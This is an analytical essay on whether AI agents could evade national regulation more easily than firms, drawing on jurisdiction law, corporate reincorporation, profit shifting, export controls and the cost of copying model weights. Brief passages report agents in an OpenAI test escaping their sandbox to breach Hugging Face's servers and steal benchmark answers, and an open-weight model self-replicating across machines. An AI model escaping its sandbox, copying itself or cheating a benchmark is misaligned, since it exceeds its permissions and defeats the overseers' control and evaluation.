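# Whether AI agents would be more mobile across jurisdictions than firms

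## The claim, and what it means for an agent or a firm to move

An AI agent is a model running in a program that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software and deal with customers, and some hobbyists leave agents running on their own machines with little supervision. Governments want to steer what agents do, usually through a mechanism, which is a set of rules, rewards and penalties for those subject to it. A mechanism needs an enforcer, usually a state, that can attach consequences to conduct and carry them out. This is fairly simple with a company, because officials can reach its offices, managers and bank accounts. Because an agent is software, some writers infer that it could leave a country with unwelcome rules far more easily than a company can, so no single enforcer could hold it to its rules.

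This reasoning predates AI agents. Froomkin (1996), in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, argued that a country could do little to cut its citizens off from the rest of the world without destroying much of the Internet's value to them. People could therefore, in some circumstances, arrange their dealings to avoid domestic law, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, applied the idea to AI, using offshore finance as the model, and predicted that large numbers of lawyers and consultants would help AI companies exploit the gaps between national rules.

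The most direct comparison of agents with firms is Jack Wiseman's short essay *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, published in the online magazine Inference on 13 February 2025. Wiseman (2025) begins with companies that already choose between jurisdictions, such as Tesla and SpaceX, which moved their registration from Delaware to Texas. Where companies have that much choice, Wiseman argues, countries and states race to the bottom for their business. The race is slowed by companies' ties to their headquarters, management and shareholders, and by their wish to sell in the big economies and list their shares in New York. AI weakens some of these ties because, as agents take over more of a company's work, more of its labor "can hop between datacentres", whereas human staff mostly stay where they live. A firm composed entirely of AIs, which Wiseman thinks possible in some industries, would have even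 more choice.

Wiseman hedges this heavily. In the essay's main example, AI that designs and interprets experiments would free scientific research from the few places where the best scientists work, but the practical know-how and specialized equipment would still be in existing laboratories, and Wiseman declines to predict where science would end up. Once specialized human labor matters less, Wiseman argues, location would depend on the supply of computing for running models, friendly regulation and cheap electricity. Computing and electricity come from facilities with a physical location, so even on Wiseman's account, a firm that replaces its staff with agents replaces some of its dependence on where people are with dependence on where those facilities are.

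Others go further. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao, Zhang and Song consider agents that can move between hosting companies, operate across countries and pay through financial networks open to anyone. They suggest that "location- or entity-based regulation" may work less well on such agents. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, expects agents whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) sit in no single place where a person could shut them down. Ball calls this inevitable and sees only one technical limit, which is that such agents must find and pay for enough computing to run.

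### The argument in four premises

The strong form of the claim, on which no single enforcer can bind agents, needs more steps than its short statements suggest. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The productive parts of an agent are data.
2. Data crosses borders at almost no cost.
3. Some country will host the agent and recognize its dealings.
4. The agent keeps its customers, money and reputation after the move.

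If all four hold, then any one enforcer's mechanism binds only those who choose to stay.

The argument needs all four conditions to hold. If an agent depends on something other than data, such as scarce chips, copying its files abroad is only part of the move. If copying is expensive, an enforcer can impose burdens up to roughly that expense before agents leave. Without a willing host, an agent has nowhere to go. And an agent that loses its customers when it moves escapes the rules only by giving up the business they covered.

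The first two premises concern relocation cost, which is what an actor spends on the move. The premise about customers, money and reputation concerns access loss, which is what an actor forgoes after a move because the enforcer it left can still deny it customers, assets, suppliers or partners. An actor gains by leaving only when the rules cost it more than relocation and access loss combined. It is easy to show that an agent's relocation cost is lower than a firm's, but this alone doesn't establish that agents would be more mobile, because a lower relocation cost doesn't reduce access loss.

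There is decent evidence that some jurisdictions will be willing hosts. Nussbaum points to shipping, where owners register a disproportionate share of the world's large vessels in a few small countries such as Panama and Liberia, mostly to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. The registering countries profit from this. *AI regulation* treats regulation as a game between governments and AI companies, in which companies can likewise induce local jurisdictions to form low-regulation regimes by sharing the gains of arbitrage with them.

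Argentina may become a real case. In May 2026 its government proposed a new legal category, the non-human corporation, which AI agents could run and which could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders. The government is pitching this to investors along with a low corporate tax rate and a promise to leave AI unregulated. The bill was still in a Senate committee on 19 August, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). It would also require more human involvement than the pitch implies. According to legal analyses summarized in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous format needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

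Argentina's president, Javier Milei, defended the plan in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President, 2026) against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had objected that nobody can punish an AI. Milei replied that the law could dissolve such a company, attach its assets or hold it liable. If he is right, courts that uphold an agent's contracts can also rule against the agent, so an agent that moves to such a host to escape one enforcer becomes subject to another. This doesn't refute the argument, whose conclusion concerns any *one* enforcer, but the premise about hosts supports only the claim that an agent can choose among enforcers, not that it can avoid them all.

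### The parts of an agent

Whether an agent's productive parts are data depends on what those parts are. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an April 2026 post about a service that runs long tasks for customers, lists them unusually clearly. The central part is a Claude model, whose weights need powerful chips to run. The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. In Anthropic's service, the harness is a loop that calls the model and passes on the tool requests it returns. A session log records everything that has happened so far. A sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, lets the agent run code and edit files. The last part is credentials, the access tokens for outside services, many of which Anthropic keeps in a vault that code running in the sandbox cannot reach.

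Anthropic's engineers first put the harness, log and sandbox into one software container, and lost the whole session whenever the container failed. They then separated the parts so that each could fail or be replaced independently. Now, when a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The engineers write that they assume nothing about the number or location of the "brains or hands" that a model will need. In principle, then, the model could run in one country, the sandbox in another and the log in a third, and the agent would have no single location.

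Counting agents is hard for similar reasons. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances built on several models, and that AIs can copy, split and merge. When a firm moves staff abroad, they leave the home country, but an agent usually "moves" by making a copy, and the original keeps running until somebody stops it.

The first premise holds for the weights, the harness and the log, which are all files. Chips are not files. Credentials fit the premise only partly, because a token is data that can be copied but is useful only if another party accepts it, and a bank can cancel a token instantly. An agent's operator also may not hold all the files. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its operator can have a complete set. Customers can reach a closed-weight model only through its developer or licensed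 hosts, so the operator has a harness, a log and an account, and the account works only as long as the developer allows it.

An agent can act on other computers without moving to them, as an incident from July 2026 shows. During a test at OpenAI, agents broke out of their sandbox, found a connection to the Internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a benchmark. As Ball noted in Hyperdimensional, the agents' weights ran on OpenAI's computers the whole time, and someone could have walked up to those machines and switched them off.

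### Making rules, judging and enforcing

A country's legal authority over an actor also has several parts. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the division that American lawyers use, which comes from the fourth Restatement of US foreign relations law, a 2018 reference work. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for certain people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, chiefly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. Each power has different legal limits, so an actor can move beyond the reach of one while remaining subject to another.

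A state can make rules for some people and conduct outside its territory. According to the Restatement, customary international law lets a state regulate a subject with which it has a "genuine connection". A connecting factor is the fact that supplies this connection and so brings an actor under a rule, such as where a company is registered, where its machines run, or where its customers live. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* lists conduct on a state's territory, the status of people and interests in things present there, conduct elsewhere that has or is intended to have a substantial effect there, and the activities of the state's own nationals anywhere. Extracts in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, part of an open legal casebook, show that the fourth edition keeps both territory and effects.

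Effects are an important item in this list because an actor can cause them without entering the country. Ryngaert cites a 1993 decision in which the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurance companies in the United Kingdom because their alleged conspiracy had harmed insurers in the United States. The companies were already subject to British competition rules, but the Court did not regard that as an obstacle. The minimum connection required is unsettled. Ryngaert asks whether merely clearing a dollar payment through an American bank is enough, and has argued elsewhere that it is not.

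Enforcement is much more limited by territory than lawmaking or court rulings are. A legislature can pass a law about someone abroad, and a court can sometimes rule against that person in their absence, but the state's officers cannot ordinarily seize a bank account in another country unless that country cooperates. Somebody who has left may therefore be subject to a rule, lose a case under it and pay nothing. Enforcement is the power that matters most for the claim about agents, because a mechanism binds an agent that has gone abroad only if something of value to the agent or its owner remains within the enforcer's reach.

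### Four things that can move separately

"Moving" can mean at least four different things for an agent or a firm. It can change its legal seat, which is where it is registered and need not be where it works. It can change where it operates, such as where its staff sit or its servers run. It can move its assets, such as bank deposits and equipment. It can also change the market it serves.

In Nussbaum's imagined propaganda business, the legal seat, computing, profits and customer are all in different countries. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a text-generating model from a firm in Ireland, runs it in a leased data center in Brazil, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. The buyer is a political party in a fifth country, which wants to swing an election there. Nussbaum argues that if shipowners can register huge, easily tracked vessels in whichever country has the rules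 they prefer, software owners will find it even easier to do the same. That seems right about the legal seat, but the argument is weaker for markets, because a ship under Panama's flag still has to enter the port where its cargo is going, and the authorities there can inspect it.

Suppose a firm in Dublin employs forty people to settle motor-insurance claims from drivers in France and Germany. To escape the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, the firm replaces its Irish staff and servers with a team and a data center in Singapore, then registers in Bermuda. The GDPR still applies, because organizations outside the EU remain subject to it when they target people inside, as *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) explains. The connecting factor is the drivers' location, which hasn't changed. The firm has changed its seat and its place of operation, but to end the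 obligation it would have to stop handling French and German claims. *Governance by Design* (2026) attributes a similar reach to the EU's AI Act, which covers systems on the EU market wherever their provider is.

If the firm also moved its assets out of Europe, a French regulator could still find it in breach of the rule but would have no deposits there to seize. The regulator would have to act through whatever remained in Europe, most obviously the French insurers that pay the firm's fees.

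### Three test cases

This claims business allows a fair comparison between firms and agents because software can do nearly all of the work, including reading the accident report, checking it against the policy, asking for missing documents and offering a settlement. Three versions of the business do the same work for the same insurers.

The claims firm is the one in Dublin, with forty human staff, a lease, a bank account and contracts with insurers.

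In the second version, the same firm has handed the work to an owned agent, meaning one whose actions people can trace to a person or company that answers for them. The firm still signs the contracts, collects the fees and pays if the agent wrongly rejects a claim. The seat, the assets and the customers all belong to the firm, and only the place of operation is in any sense the agent's own. Moving the agent to a data center in Singapore overnight therefore moves one part of the firm's business and leaves the rest in Dublin.

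The last version has the same model, harness and log, but no owner anyone can find. In their August 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson call an agent untethered when there is no "meaningful or actionable" way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. They describe several ways this could happen. A creator who meant to supervise the agent might die or disappear. The owner on paper might be a shell company with no money to pay a claim. Or one agent might start another, which starts a third, until the chain is too long to trace back. In *operation chokepoint for ai agents*, Broughel stresses that the first two can happen by accident or through ordinary company law, without a dramatic escape.

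The untethered claims agent has no registration to change and no staff to relocate, and it can run wherever it can get computing power. It still needs French and German insurers to send it claims and pay it for settling them. Cowen and Pearson note that AI agents cannot currently legally hold assets, so it would have to keep its fees in someone else's name or somewhere the law doesn't easily reach. It also could not sue an insurer that refused to pay.

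## How easily firms change jurisdiction

How easily a firm changes jurisdiction depends on what it is moving. A large company can change its legal seat with a shareholder vote and some paperwork, and it can book profits in a country where it employs hardly anyone. Companies move their factories and staff much less readily, and a few may be unable to leave their home country at all.

### Moving the legal seat

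In January 2024 a judge in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, cancelled a $56 billion pay package for Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla moved its registration to Texas that June. *Is “DExit” real?* (Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, 2026) lists Dropbox, Roblox, Coinbase and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that have also chosen Texas or Nevada over Delaware.

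Several legal changes made these moves easier. Until August 2022, a Delaware corporation could convert directly into a company of another state only if every stockholder agreed, though it could avoid this requirement by merging into a new subsidiary in the destination state. The Delaware legislature replaced unanimity with a majority vote, according to the law firm Morris Nichols (2022). Wiseman mistakenly credits a court ruling with the change. In 2023 the legislature did the same for moves to other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2023).

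Directors still faced the risk that a Delaware judge would make them prove the move was fair to shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court removed most of that risk in February 2025, in a case about a planned move to Nevada. As Hoggatt and colleagues explain, judges now defer to an informed board unless the directors or a controlling shareholder stand to gain something concrete that other shareholders don't, such as escaping a lawsuit already under way. Texas and Nevada have also become more attractive places to incorporate. Texas opened a specialized business court in 2024, and a 2025 law lets its corporations set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the stock, that shareholders must own before suing directors on the company's behalf. Nevada now protects directors and officers from liability except for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of the law.

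Even so, few companies have left. Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends* used securities filings to track listed companies worth at least $250 million, and found that 33 left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026 while five moved in. *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, by the shareholder advisory firm ISS, counted 2,686 of 4,297 American companies as incorporated in Delaware in 2025, so the departures are roughly 1 percent of the state's listed companies. Delaware's share of American companies going public also rose, from 77 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in the first half of 2026, although the largest by far, SpaceX, chose Texas.

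Companies that leave tend to have one dominant owner. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, most of those that proposed a move between January 2024 and March 2026 were technology companies with a founder in charge or a controlling shareholder. Michael Dell held 78 percent of the votes at Dell Technologies when it moved to Texas in June 2026. The aircraft maker Archer Aviation proposed the same move to its shareholders that month and got only 31 percent support. Investors don't seem to care much where a company has its legal home. *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026), from the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative, reports an average share price change of −0.22 percent on the day of the announcement across 47 companies, although with so few companies the true average could be anything from a fall of about 1 percent to a small rise.

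Delaware still took the threat of companies leaving seriously, because their franchise taxes supply about 30 percent of its general revenue. In March 2025 it gave boards safer ways to approve deals with controlling shareholders and narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. A few departures, and the fear of more, changed the rules for every company that stayed. This is decent evidence for Wiseman's race to the bottom, at least where the rules depend only on a company's legal seat.

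But a new legal seat changes few of the rules a company must follow. The seat mainly determines the law that governs relations among directors, officers and shareholders. Tesla's move to Texas didn't change the safety rules for its cars or the labor law at its factories. It also didn't end the dispute over Musk's pay. Six months after Tesla became a Texas company, the Delaware judge refused to let a second shareholder vote revive his pay package, and Musk's appeal went to the Delaware Supreme Court.

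### Booking profits where few people work

Companies can also move profits on paper, and this has much larger effects. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) measured it in *The Missing Profits of Nations* by comparing foreign-owned firms with local firms inside each tax haven. Local firms usually make 30 to 40 cents of pre-tax profit per dollar of wages, while foreign-owned firms in Ireland made about $8. The economists assume that the two ratios would be equal without tax planning, and they count the excess as shifted profit. For example, if foreign-owned firms in a haven paid $10 billion in wages and booked $80 billion in profit, while local firms made 50 cents per dollar of wages, the expected profit would be $5 billion and the shifted profit $75 billion.

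Adding up the havens, Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $616 billion in 2015, or 36 percent of the profits they made outside their parent companies' home countries. The share of all corporate profit is much smaller. Differences in capital, such as foreign-owned firms using more machinery and fewer workers, can explain at most a tenth of the excess. A second estimate, based on unusually large payments of royalties, interest and fees into havens, came to $649 billion. The close agreement between two methods using different data strengthens the estimate, though it depends on which countries count as havens. Their list includes Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

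*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, a 2026 update by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, finds that the share had fallen slightly to 34 percent by 2023, although the amount shifted had grown to $1,038 billion, about 7 percent of all corporate profits worldwide. The share peaked just before a 2018 American tax reform, then fell because American multinationals shifted less. Companies based elsewhere shifted 27 percent of their foreign profits in 2018 and 31 percent in 2023.

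Companies commonly transfer their patents, trademarks or algorithms to a subsidiary in a tax haven, and their other subsidiaries then pay royalties to use them. The engineers who wrote the algorithms and the customers who use them stay where they are. Firms can therefore already separate the ownership and income of software from the people who make it, and do so on a very large scale. An AI agent that could do the same would have no great advantage over a multinational, although it might have one over the forty-person claims firm in Dublin, which has no department of tax lawyers.

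### Moving plants and jobs

The best evidence on real moves comes from American states, which set their own corporate taxes. Giroud and Rauh (2019), in *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity*, used census records from 1977 to 2011 on firms with at least 100 employees and operations in two or more states. Because states often change taxes when their economies are changing anyway, they compared two legal types of business in the same state. Ordinary corporations pay the corporate tax, whereas the owners of partnerships and similar businesses pay personal income tax on the profits. Each type responded only to its own tax. If a weak economy were driving the results, a rise in the corporate tax should have coincided with closures of both types.

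One study found that when a state raises its corporate tax by one percentage point, corporations cut their number of establishments there (shops, plants and offices) by 0.52 percent, and employment at each remaining establishment falls by about 0.4 percent. Suppose a state where corporations have 1,000 establishments, each with 50 employees (the sample average), raises the tax from 6 to 7 percent. About five establishments would close, with a loss of 260 jobs, and the rest would shed about 200 more, for a total of 460 jobs out of 50,000. Roughly half of those, about 230 jobs, would move to other states where the same firms operate.

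Firms respond more over time. Giroud and Rauh estimate a ten-year elasticity of 1.2, which means the number of establishments falls by 1.2 percent for each 1 percent reduction in the share of profit a firm keeps after tax. In the example, about 12 establishments would go rather than five. Suárez Serrato and Zidar had earlier estimated a ten-year elasticity of 4, or about 40 establishments, using data for whole states rather than single establishments. Giroud and Rauh attribute most of the difference to local economic conditions that change along with taxes, which their method can filter out.

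These figures probably overstate how readily firms in general would move between countries. Every firm in the sample worked in several states, so it could shift work to a site it already had. American states also share a currency and a language, and workers can move between them without visas. However, the loss of 0.5 percent of establishments is not directly comparable with the 34 percent of foreign profits, because a one-point tax change is tiny compared with the gap between a high-tax country and a haven. Scaling the estimate up to a ten-point change, which is much larger than most of the changes in the data, gives a loss of 5 percent of establishments in the short run and 12 percent over a decade, so some plants and offices do move, but slowly.

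A state can also make such moves pointless by taxing something else. When a firm operates in several states, each state uses a formula to decide how much of the firm's profit to tax. Until 1992, California gave equal weight to the firm's sales, payroll and property in the state, so moving workers to Nevada reduced the Californian tax bill. Since 2013 only sales have counted. A firm that already pays tax in California and moves half its staff to Nevada now owes California the same as before, provided its Californian customers keep buying. Giroud and Rauh found that firms moved most where payroll and property had the largest weight. This evidence from real firms supports the earlier point that a rule tied to customers still applies after a firm relocates its work.

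### How governments responded

National governments have tried to make departures less profitable in three main ways. One is an exit tax, which treats a company that moves its assets or tax residence abroad as if it had sold those assets. EU members have had to levy one since 2020. Suppose the Dublin claims firm has software that cost €2 million to write and is now worth €10 million, and transfers it to a company in Bermuda. Ireland would tax the €8 million gain at 12.5 percent, so the firm would owe €1 million. The tax depends on what the software is worth, so the firm would owe it even though copying the files costs almost nothing.

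Anti-inversion rules target a company that puts a new foreign parent on top of itself while its business and shareholders stay mostly the same. Under a 2004 American law, if the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new parent, the United States taxes that parent as an American company. Ownership between 60 and 80 percent brings milder penalties. The rules exempt a group with substantial business in the new country, which Treasury regulations define as at least a quarter of its staff, assets and income. An American company can move its seat from Delaware to Texas with a vote, but the rules greatly reduce the tax it would save by moving to Ireland, unless a good part of its business moves too or it merges with a large foreign company. These rules and Europe's exit taxes still apply in 2026.

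The third response is a global minimum tax, which more than 135 countries backed in 2021. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, it applies to multinationals with revenue above €750 million and sets a minimum rate of 15 percent in every country where they operate. If a German group books €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent, Germany can collect the missing €10 million (less if the group has staff and equipment in the haven). The haven may instead collect it through a domestic top-up tax. Either way the group pays 15 percent, so shifting the profit to the haven saves it much less than before. If neither Germany nor the haven collects the tax, other countries can.

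The United States withdrew from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025. A year later, 147 countries and territories accepted a compromise that the OECD, which runs the scheme, calls "side by side". For financial years starting in 2026, it exempts groups with an American parent from the tax collected by parent countries and from the backstop, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. These groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them, according to the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for tax transparency. Other countries may apply for the same exemption in 2027 and 2028.

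The remaining tax still raises a lot of money. Ireland's government expects it to bring in €5 billion next year (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large receipts, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). A haven can raise its tax without losing companies if they have few better places to go.

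Speck wonders whether countries will now compete through tax incentives instead. They may, but the compromise gives special treatment to incentives that depend on real activity in a country, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* calls "substance-based". That would shift the competition toward plants and staff, which companies move least readily. The tax also doesn't apply to companies with revenue below €750 million, and the Dublin claims firm is far below that threshold.

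### Whether a frontier AI company could leave America

Strict regulation or political pressure might give the companies that build the most capable AI models strong reasons to leave the United States. One example of such pressure is the threat to cut Anthropic off from defense contracts after it disputed the Pentagon's terms of use. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop these companies from leaving and probably would. To escape the government's leverage, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, rather than just register abroad and keep renting American data centers.

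The first obstacle to an AI company leaving the United States is its chips. Advanced AI chips fall under American export controls, which the president can tighten without Congress. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export, even if the company keeps it. Redwood Research thinks smuggling is hopeless for a frontier company, because it would need to move millions of chips and smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. The government already watches these companies, and the chips are concentrated in a small number of very visible buildings.

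The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets the government freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, if the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents have read that phrase broadly. The law would matter even to a company that left its chips behind, since it could hardly set up abroad without dealing with foreign banks, landlords or suppliers. Redwood Research thinks the government could also use it to stop the company from sending its model weights abroad. Executives who went ahead anyway could go to prison, as could anyone at a bank, cloud provider or shipping company who helped them.

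Even if the company accepted all these losses and its staff left with only their savings, it would need new chips. The United States could press chipmakers not to supply them by threatening the chipmakers' access to American equipment and software. Even paying salaries would be difficult, because nearly every large international bank does business in America and would probably turn the company away. The company would also be without its models. Secretly taking the weights would be hard to conceal, because a highly capable model would appear abroad with no sign of the enormous training run needed to make it.

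In the terms used earlier, export controls and asset freezes raise the relocation cost, while losing banks and chip suppliers is access loss. The access-loss argument is more convincing because it applies even if the company manages to leave. The legal case for stopping the weights at the border has a weakness that Redwood Research doesn't discuss. The emergency powers law exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Whether the exemption covers model weights is unsettled, and export controls on the weights might get around it.

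The other uncertainty is whether the government would have the political will to block a move. Redwood Research expects front-page coverage, alarm among security officials and support from both parties for blocking it, and compares it to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. No frontier company has tried to leave, so this is a forecast. The current administration has been fairly relaxed about chip exports, but those earn money for American companies and a departure would not, so to that extent the forecast seems right. If so, frontier companies can't bargain over regulation by threatening to leave, as companies did successfully in Delaware.

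### The same barriers for a small firm

Now suppose the claims firm is in Denver instead of Dublin. It has forty staff, works for American insurers and wants to move to Toronto. It owns no AI chips, so export controls on them don't stop it. It can switch its account from a data center in Virginia to one in Canada. A move by forty people can also happen without major news coverage.

The law behind the emergency powers sets no minimum firm size. The Treasury regularly puts individuals and very small companies on its sanctions lists, and a small firm would probably suffer more from being listed than a large one. It would lose its bank account and its access to American AI models within days, and it couldn't afford years in court. But somebody in the government has to decide that the firm is worth listing. An official seems unlikely to call a forty-person firm that processes car-insurance claims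 an extraordinary threat, or even to hear that it had left. Banks and suppliers also have no reason to refuse a customer that isn't on a list.

Most of the barriers that Redwood Research describes apply to frontier companies because the government cares so much about them. The government has these powers over small firms too, but is unlikely to use them. Like the Dublin firm, though, the Denver firm remains tied to its market. If its work broke Ohio's rules on claims, the state could penalize the Ohio insurer that hired it, and the insurer would then find another contractor.

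The departure of one forty-person firm doesn't matter to the U.S. government, but ten thousand departures would. Officials could not investigate and list each firm, so they would need a general rule, such as an exit tax or a requirement that insurers use only approved contractors. Agents that can do a small firm's work and multiply by copying would create that need much sooner than human firms do.

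## Copying an agent's model, software and memory to another country

An agent is easy to copy because it consists mostly of files, and modern networks can transfer even very large files quickly. The largest part is usually the model. On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral released the 1 trillion weights, or parameters, of Mistral Large 4, which it describes as the strongest open model for coding agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that anyone can download the model from the website Hugging Face.

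### How long a trillion parameters take to move

At one byte per parameter, a common format, the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits (10 gigabits) a second, as many data centers have, can send them in about 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit a second, which some homes have, the transfer takes about 2 hours 13 minutes. Developers also store models at two bytes per parameter, or compress them to about half a byte with some loss of precision. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, that can hold the model.

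| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes | 15 |
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 |
| 0.5 | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes | 4 |

The one-byte version only just fits on eight chips, which together have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. That leaves 128 gigabytes for the data it works with as it runs. Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters at a time, but the selection keeps changing, so all of them have to stay loaded. Mistral also offers a compressed version that runs on four of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Those four have less than 800 gigabytes in total, so the compressed version must use less than a byte per parameter.

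These times assume ideal conditions, and a busy connection across an ocean could be much slower. But even at a tenth of the home speed, the one-byte version would arrive within a day. If a cloud company charged ten cents for each gigabyte sent out, moving the model would cost $100. In the earlier exit tax example, Ireland charged the Dublin claims firm €1 million for transferring its software to Bermuda, so the tax on a move can be thousands of times the cost of copying.

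The harness is usually tiny compared with the model, but the agent's memory and working files may not be. Suppose the claims business keeps 100,000 claim files, each with 10 megabytes of photographs, letters and reports. Together they take up a terabyte, as much as the model, and would take no longer to send. But they contain the names, addresses and perhaps injuries of French and German drivers. The GDPR generally lets a firm send such data outside the EU only if the destination protects it comparably or the firm adopts safeguards, such as standard contract terms. An owned agent's memory may therefore be harder to move lawfully than its model.

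### Agents that use open-weight models

To move an agent that runs on Mistral Large 4 from Dublin to Singapore, its operator only has to transfer the harness, memory and files. The operator can delete the Dublin copy of the model and download another in Singapore. If the Irish police seized the Dublin server before the transfer, the operator would lose any files that had no backup, but could replace the model the same afternoon.

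The U.S. government could press Hugging Face, an American company, to take a model down, but that would do little about copies already on other people's machines. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The copying doesn't necessarily need a person either. In a May 2026 test by Palisade Research, an open-weight model copied itself across prepared machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

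The premise that copying is cheap therefore holds for these agents, but a downloaded model stays as it was on the day of its release. Mistral trained its model for three more weeks between an early preview and the October release, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28 to 41 percent. At that pace, an old copy can fall behind quickly. The operator usually can't rebuild the model from scratch either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

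An agent that moves abroad keeps its present abilities but relies on developers for better ones. A government can forbid developers on its territory to publish new models, though it can't recall those already published. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A ban in one country would still leave developers elsewhere free to publish.

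### Agents that use closed-weight models

The operator of a closed-weight agent can send its harness, memory and files to Singapore, but not its model. The operator must therefore either keep the provider's permission to use the model or switch to another one.

Providers already make that consent depend on geography. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where customers may use their models, and neither list includes China or Russia. Both companies serve Ireland and Singapore, so an operator moving an agent from Dublin to Singapore would keep access to their models. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms based in a country it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese-owned claims firm therefore couldn't use Anthropic's models even if it ran its agent in Dublin.

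The provider's own government can also cut off an agent. On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the order to concern about a way around Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Access began to return on 1 July, after the government lifted the order, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

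If the Dublin claims firm had given its work to an agent that used Fable 5, the agent would have stopped that evening, although the firm, its servers and its customers were all in Europe. Moving to Singapore or Bermuda wouldn't have helped. The forty human employees the agent replaced could have kept working in any of these places, and no foreign official could have stopped all forty with one letter. In this respect a closed-weight agent is less mobile than a firm, because it remains subject to its provider's government wherever it goes.

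The damage would have been limited, since the firm could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. But access to the newest models may become less dependable. Around the time Fable returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. The law firm Steptoe notes that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it.

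### What an agent loses by changing models

An operator who loses access to a closed model, or wants to be free of its provider, can switch to an open one. How much performance the operator gives up depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and its price at 60 percent of the closed model's. Mozilla promotes open-source software and so has an interest in reporting a small gap, but the research group Epoch AI also estimates a short lag, of about four months.

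Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. It converts this lag into task length using data from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. For closed models, this length has doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). When a closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, an open one can manage tasks of about 7 hours. The length has doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months, so the gap may shrink.

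According to Mozilla, either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours. Most motor-insurance claims take a person much less time than that, so the claims agent would probably lose little by switching. An agent that runs a software project for several days would lose more.

However, an average can hide big differences between models. Mistral reported that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 40 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 31 percent. But on a test of finding and repairing security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 29 percent and DeepSeek's model scored 76 percent. An operator who chose a replacement by its Terminal-Bench score could end up with a model that is much worse at security work.

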